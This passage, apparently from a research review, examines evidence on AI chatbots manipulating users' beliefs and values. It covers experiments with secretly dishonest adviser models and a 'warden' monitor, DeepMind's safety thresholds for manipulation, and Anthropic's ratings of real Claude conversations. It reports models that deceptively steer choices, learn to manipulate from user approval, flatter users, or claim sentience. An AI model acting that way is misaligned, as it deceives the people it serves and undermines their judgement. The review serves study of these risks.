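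The size of the effect also depends on how obvious the manipulation is. Smith and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who had tried an early version of the model. Its manipulation was often so blatant that they recognized it without help and had little reason to read the disclosures, so the researchers made the model subtler for the main experiment.

Everyone in the main experiment talked to a model with a harmful aim, so it can't show whether the disclosures would also put people off honest advice. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of advice with 120 people. Each person chose a job candidate, a fund to invest in, a business strategy to pitch and how much access to give a coding assistant. In two of these four tasks, picked at random, the model advising them secretly pushed an option that was worse for them, and in the other two it was honest. Some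 participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and privately warned them of possible manipulation.

People chose what the dishonest adviser wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. Because the researchers assigned the warden at random, the 35-point drop measures the effect of the warnings. The drop was 45 points for the investment and 19 for the job candidate, though the 19-point drop could be due to chance. The 65.4% figure doesn't measure how many people the adviser swayed, because some would have chosen the bold strategy or the weaker candidate anyway.

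The warden also made people less likely to take good advice. When the adviser was honest, the share who made the appropriate choice fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring task, the warden sometimes misclassified ordinary discussion of candidates' strengths and weaknesses as steering. In the investment task, it sometimes flagged advice to seek the best expected return as suspicious, which reinforced the worries of people already concerned about the worst case.

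Whether such warnings help overall depends on how common dishonest advisers are. If preventing a bad choice does as much good as losing a good choice does harm, these figures imply that the warden would be worth having only if more than about one adviser in five were dishonest, since 35.0 × 0.2 is roughly 8.6 × 0.8. The true threshold could be lower, because losing some of the good choices did no harm. For example, when the coding assistant asked for access to a folder, people with a warden often offered to upload individual files instead.

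### Beliefs, preferences and costly choices

These experiments measured different things, and few of the measures isolate preferences:

| Experiment | Beliefs | Stated preferences | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Which split of the money would earn most | Support for a policy; preferred supplement | Petitions, requests for advice, and giving up or risking small bonuses |
| Shen and colleagues | Agreement with general statements | Not measured separately | None |
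| Smith and colleagues | Agreement with general statements | Not measured separately | None |
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Not measured separately | Not measured separately | Decisions in imaginary situations |

The finance task asked people to maximize profit over five years. If the model persuades them that the risky fund will grow faster, they will move money into it even if their attitude to risk hasn't changed. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise told participants in their investment task to aim for the highest return. A dishonest adviser could change people's decisions only by changing their beliefs about how to reach that goal, or by distracting them from it.

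The supplement task has the same problem, although it looks more like a test of preferences. One sleep tablet works within 20 minutes for 90% of users and leaves 30% of them groggy in the morning. The other takes 60 to 90 minutes and has few side effects. Suppose Bob chooses the slow tablet, and the model then convinces him that the grogginess is exaggerated. He switches to the fast one but still cares as much about a clear head. To test for a change in his preferences, researchers could ask before and after the conversation how much longer he would lie awake to avoid a groggy morning. If his answer fell from an hour to ten minutes while his beliefs about the tablets stayed the same, the conversation would have changed what he wanted.

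In the policy experiments, explicit steering had a smaller effect on more demanding actions. Among people who started on the other side, the share who switched was about 18 percentage points higher with explicit steering than with the cards. Among all participants, the share who signed a petition was about 7 points higher and the share who donated was about 3 points higher, though the difference in donations could be chance. A real change of view could still produce only a small effect on donations.

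In finance, the share of people who staked their bonus was about 10 percentage points higher after explicit steering than after the cards. But they were betting on a strategy they had just chosen. The difference reflects either more confidence in that strategy or more willingness to gamble a dollar. Researchers would need to ask another question to tell which.

These experiments also can't show whether the changes last, because they measured people's views or choices during or shortly after the conversation. Their design makes follow-up difficult, since researchers who have secretly steered people towards harmful beliefs should tell them so at once, which probably undoes some of the effect. If beliefs returned to normal a month later, that might be because people were told about the steering rather than because time had passed.

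Honest persuasion is easier to follow up, because researchers have no harmful effects to correct. Shen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues in which AI advice changed people's beliefs, and the change lasted after the conversations ended. This, too, was a change in beliefs rather than in what people want. Kirk and colleagues studied chat preferences over a much longer period, two years, but they had no comparison group that stayed away from chat models, so their study can't show what the models changed.

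A month-long trial could randomly assign people to two versions of an everyday assistant, such as one trained on users' ratings and one trained without them. Neither version would need to be given a harmful aim. Researchers could ask participants about trade-offs like Bob's at the start, at the end, and four weeks after everyone had switched to the same assistant. The trial would also test for gradual influence, which a model has little chance to exert in a conversation of five or ten exchanges.

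### How DeepMind uses these tests before release

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for deciding when a model is capable enough to need extra safeguards. The rules define "critical capability levels", at which a model could contribute to severe harm if the company took no precautions. A model reaches the manipulation level, which DeepMind calls exploratory, if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect severe additional harm.

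Because a single round of tests could miss a fast-improving model, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) also sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level. A model that passes this threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reached the critical level, the company would add safeguards, such as monitoring for misuse, and would release the model publicly only after an internal body had accepted a written safety argument. The framework recommends only moderate protection against theft of the model, because DeepMind expects this kind of harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself in other ways.

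The test for Gemini 3 Pro was a smaller version of the policy experiments, with 610 participants. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) reports that the model used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly better at changing people's beliefs or behaviour. The company relied mainly on the second result to conclude that the model was not near the alert threshold.

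This makes sense for a rule about severe outcomes, since a tactic that changes nobody's mind is unlikely to cause a disaster. But under DeepMind's own definition, a failed attempt at manipulation still wrongs its target. The rules also focus on people deliberately using a model to manipulate others. They are less suited to chatbots like those trained on simulated users' approval, which learned to manipulate people without anyone asking them to.

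Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reported that the newer model also stayed below the threshold. Its largest effect on beliefs was an odds ratio of 3.6 compared with a non-AI baseline, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups, so if 20% of people who read cards changed their view, a ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 47% of people who talked to the model did. The model card doesn't state what ratio would set off an alert.

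The result also depends heavily on the topic of the test. In Akbulut and colleagues' nine experiments, the largest odds ratio for Gemini 3 Pro was 2.10 in policy and 4.76 in finance. A model could therefore pass or fail the same threshold depending on whether testers ask about policy or finance. King warns that behaviour in these controlled studies does not necessarily predict real-world behaviour, and says DeepMind is working on ethical ways to test more sensitive topics, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

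A propagandist may get more use out of a moderately persuasive model that always cooperates than out of a more persuasive one that refuses. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's finding, because Kowal and colleagues measured attempts and not their effect on people.

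## What do records of real chatbot conversations show?

Researchers choose the topics in experiments, but in everyday use people ask chatbots whether to leave a husband or whether the neighbours are spying on them. No ethical experiment could secretly steer people on such questions, so records of real conversations are the obvious place to look for that kind of influence. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for damage to people's autonomy in records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

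### Situational disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A conversation is disempowering to the extent that it moves someone in any of these directions. Anthropic's summary of the research gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might mislead them about which other jobs would suit them. It might get them to put a job title ahead of the creative work they care about. Or it might write a cover letter that leaves out their real motives, and they might send the letter unchanged.

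This isn't quite a definition of manipulation, because it depends on where people end up rather than on how the influence works. A chatbot that makes an honest mistake about the job market can disempower someone, while one that secretly exploits a person's loneliness does not, as long as the person ends up with true beliefs and acts on their own values.

The part about value judgements comes closest to preference manipulation. But Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean deep principles that guide a person across many situations, and Bob's taste for conspiracy videos would probably be too shallow to count. The definition also assumes that a person has authentic values to compare their judgements with. If a chatbot changed those values thoroughly, the person's new judgements would fit their new values, and someone would again have to decide whether the old or the new values were authentic.

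Transcripts seldom show what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to disempowerment. They compare it to a patient's relationship with a doctor, who controls access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The potential exists even if the doctor behaves perfectly. Disempowerment is "actualized" only when someone adopts a false belief, or makes a judgement or takes an action at odds with their values.

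### How the researchers rated 1.5 million conversations

The sample was 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed plainly irrelevant conversations, such as requests to fix code, and those in which the user had malicious aims. That left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each for three kinds of potential, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. It also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely, such as a user's vulnerability or emotional attachment to Claude. If the potential was moderate or severe, Opus looked for signs that it had been actualized. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from a model's summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of reading the conversations themselves.

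To check the ratings, one person rated 50 other conversations, all in English, on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe".

A check of 50 conversations also can't establish how common rare events are. Opus rated about 700 conversations as severe for value judgements, or 0.65% of those it examined. If it wrongly chose "severe" once in every 150 conversations, errors alone could produce that number, and the check is too small to rule this out. The first filter, in contrast, leads to undercounting. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues describe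 their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

### How common was the potential for harm?

Anthropic gives these approximate rates:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These shares are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

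The potential was most common in conversations about personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts these rates slightly higher.) The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. Potential was also more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it.

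In the severe cases for value judgements, people repeatedly asked Claude who was right in a marriage or a quarrel, and accepted its verdicts. Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what they deserved. The ratings measure how far people hand their judgement over to Claude, not how far their judgement changes. The instructions that Sharma and colleagues gave Opus allowed a conversation to be rated mild if the user persistently asked for a verdict, even if Claude answered appropriately. They also excluded cases where Claude only agreed with a value judgement the user had already made, so a chatbot that hardened people's existing values by always agreeing with them could be rated "none".

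### Why did the study find no distorted values?

Opus found signs of actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations (about 1 in 2,100). Some of these users came to believe in surveillance plots against them and ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Opus found actualized action distortion in 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600), mostly conversations in which users had sent a partner or relative a message written by Claude and then regretted it. It found no actualized distortion of value judgements.

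This zero is the result closest to preference manipulation, but it is weak evidence that none occurred. Opus could count a case only if the user had adopted a moral view from Claude and later, in the same conversation, expressed regret or discomfort about it because of Claude's influence. A user who thanked Claude for a new moral outlook would therefore not count. False beliefs did not require regret, so a user who thanked Claude for revealing an imaginary plot could count.

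The stricter rule exists because researchers can often check whether a belief is false, but without some sign of regret they can't easily tell a distorted value from one the person has thought through and accepted. However, the rule makes the user the only judge, at a time when the influence may still be working, so someone like Bob, who is happy with his conversion, can never count as a case.

A hypothetical example shows how much the test could miss. Suppose 1,500 of the 1.5 million conversations changed someone's values in a way they would reject if they noticed. If 1% of those people notice, and 2% of those who notice return to the same conversation to say so, the expected number of detectable cases is 0.3, and the most likely count is zero.

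It is also unclear how well the detector works. Sharma and colleagues found no real example of distorted value judgements to test it on. Yet they report users' approval rate for such conversations in a separate set of rated conversations, which implies that the detector flagged some there. They don't explain this apparent inconsistency.

A small experiment shows that people's moral judgements can change without any sign that this test would detect. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction after the persuasive conversations and didn't change after the control conversations. The shifts were larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realise that the chatbot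 was trying to persuade them, and they found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing.

The study had so few participants that the size of the effect is uncertain, and the finding that it grew after the conversation ended needs replication. The chatbot was also instructed to persuade, so the result doesn't show that ordinary assistants do the same. But people who don't know they were influenced can't complain about it in the transcript, so a search for regret would have missed these participants.

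### Conversations that users rated

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so to study change over a longer period, Sharma and colleagues used 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 in which users had given Claude a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025.

Anthropic had released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, shortly before that, but the rise took several months, so the releases can't fully explain it. A shift towards personal subjects can't either, because the rates also rose within those subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the people who give ratings may have changed. For instance, as models improve, fewer users have reason to complain about broken code, so conversations about troubled marriages make up a larger share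 of the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues can't separate these explanations.

Rated conversations also don't represent ordinary ones well. Actualized reality distortion occurred in about 1% of rated conversations in August 2025, roughly twenty times its rate in the December sample.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting beliefs, values or actions than to conversations in general, and this held for each of the three. Approval was also above average when users had adopted false beliefs. It was well below average when their values or actions had actually been distorted, but this nearly follows from the definitions, which generally require the user to express regret in such cases.

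A company that trains a chatbot on such ratings may reward disempowering replies, which would be a milder version of what happened with the simulated users who rewarded harmful encouragement. The evidence for this is incomplete because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. A user who wants to hear that her husband is a narcissist may approve of Claude's reply because it agrees with her, even if it hasn't changed what she wants.

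Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which supplies the reward when a chatbot learns from human feedback. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, and kept the 360 most likely to produce them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and the researchers selected replies by the preference model's score. Selecting more strongly for a high score barely changed the share of disempowering replies, which suggests that the reward did little to encourage or prevent them in these conversations.

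### What is missing from the records

The records contain no baseline showing what users would have concluded without the chatbot. Suppose Ruth asks Claude whether her sister is manipulative, and Claude says yes. Without Claude, she might have asked a friend, who might have said the same with even less hesitation, or she might have slept on it and phoned her sister. The transcript can't show what she would have done, so it can't show how much of her eventual judgement Claude caused.

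They also don't show what Ruth thought of her sister a month earlier or will think a month later. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, without linking those from the same person, so a gradual change over fifty conversations could look harmless in every one of them. The rates also don't measure how many people are affected, since 700 severe conversations could come from 700 users or from far fewer. OpenAI has published some estimates per user. According to eMarketer's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations that indicate heightened emotional attachment.

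Anthropic was studying its own product, and two of the four authors worked there. One Claude model rated conversations held by other Claude models, so it may have applied the same standard for a fair verdict and missed the same mistakes. The researchers did publish unflattering results and the full rating instructions. Other companies can apply those instructions to their own chatbots, but outsiders can't check the ratings against the original conversations, which are private.

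The company's interest matters most where the data are open to interpretation. Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated" but voluntarily give up their judgement, because they ask for verdicts and scripts and rarely push back. The transcripts do show people asking, but people in the experiments with hidden aims also asked for the advice that steered them. The ratings didn't measure what users understood about Claude's influence or why Claude answered as it did, and whether the influence was manipulative depends on both.

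### Other records of real conversations

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that about 6% of a million conversations were requests for personal guidance. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures describe Claude's replies, not whether the replies changed the people who read them.

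OpenAI's closest equivalent is an older study of emotional well-being rather than values. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, Phang, Chan and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed more than 4,000 users. According to OpenAI, the researchers compared users' answers with features of their conversations and also ran a controlled study. Transcripts alone can't establish whether people's values changed, but a similar study could ask people about their values before and after months of use.

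Outside researchers have to rely on conversations that users hand over. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Claims of sentience and declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who talk for longer may be more likely to reach those subjects. The logs record lengthy exchanges, but the study included only people who reported harm and had no comparison group.

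A larger public collection, WildChat, holds a million ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share between April 2023 and May 2024. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of how WildChat users phrase their requests, notes that the collection's scrambled network addresses let researchers trace behaviour over time. Researchers could apply the published Claude instructions to WildChat and check whether people leave more judgements to ChatGPT over time. However, the collection predates today's models, and *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) warns that it doesn't represent all ChatGPT use. People who know that strangers will read their conversations may also avoid private subjects, such as their marriages.
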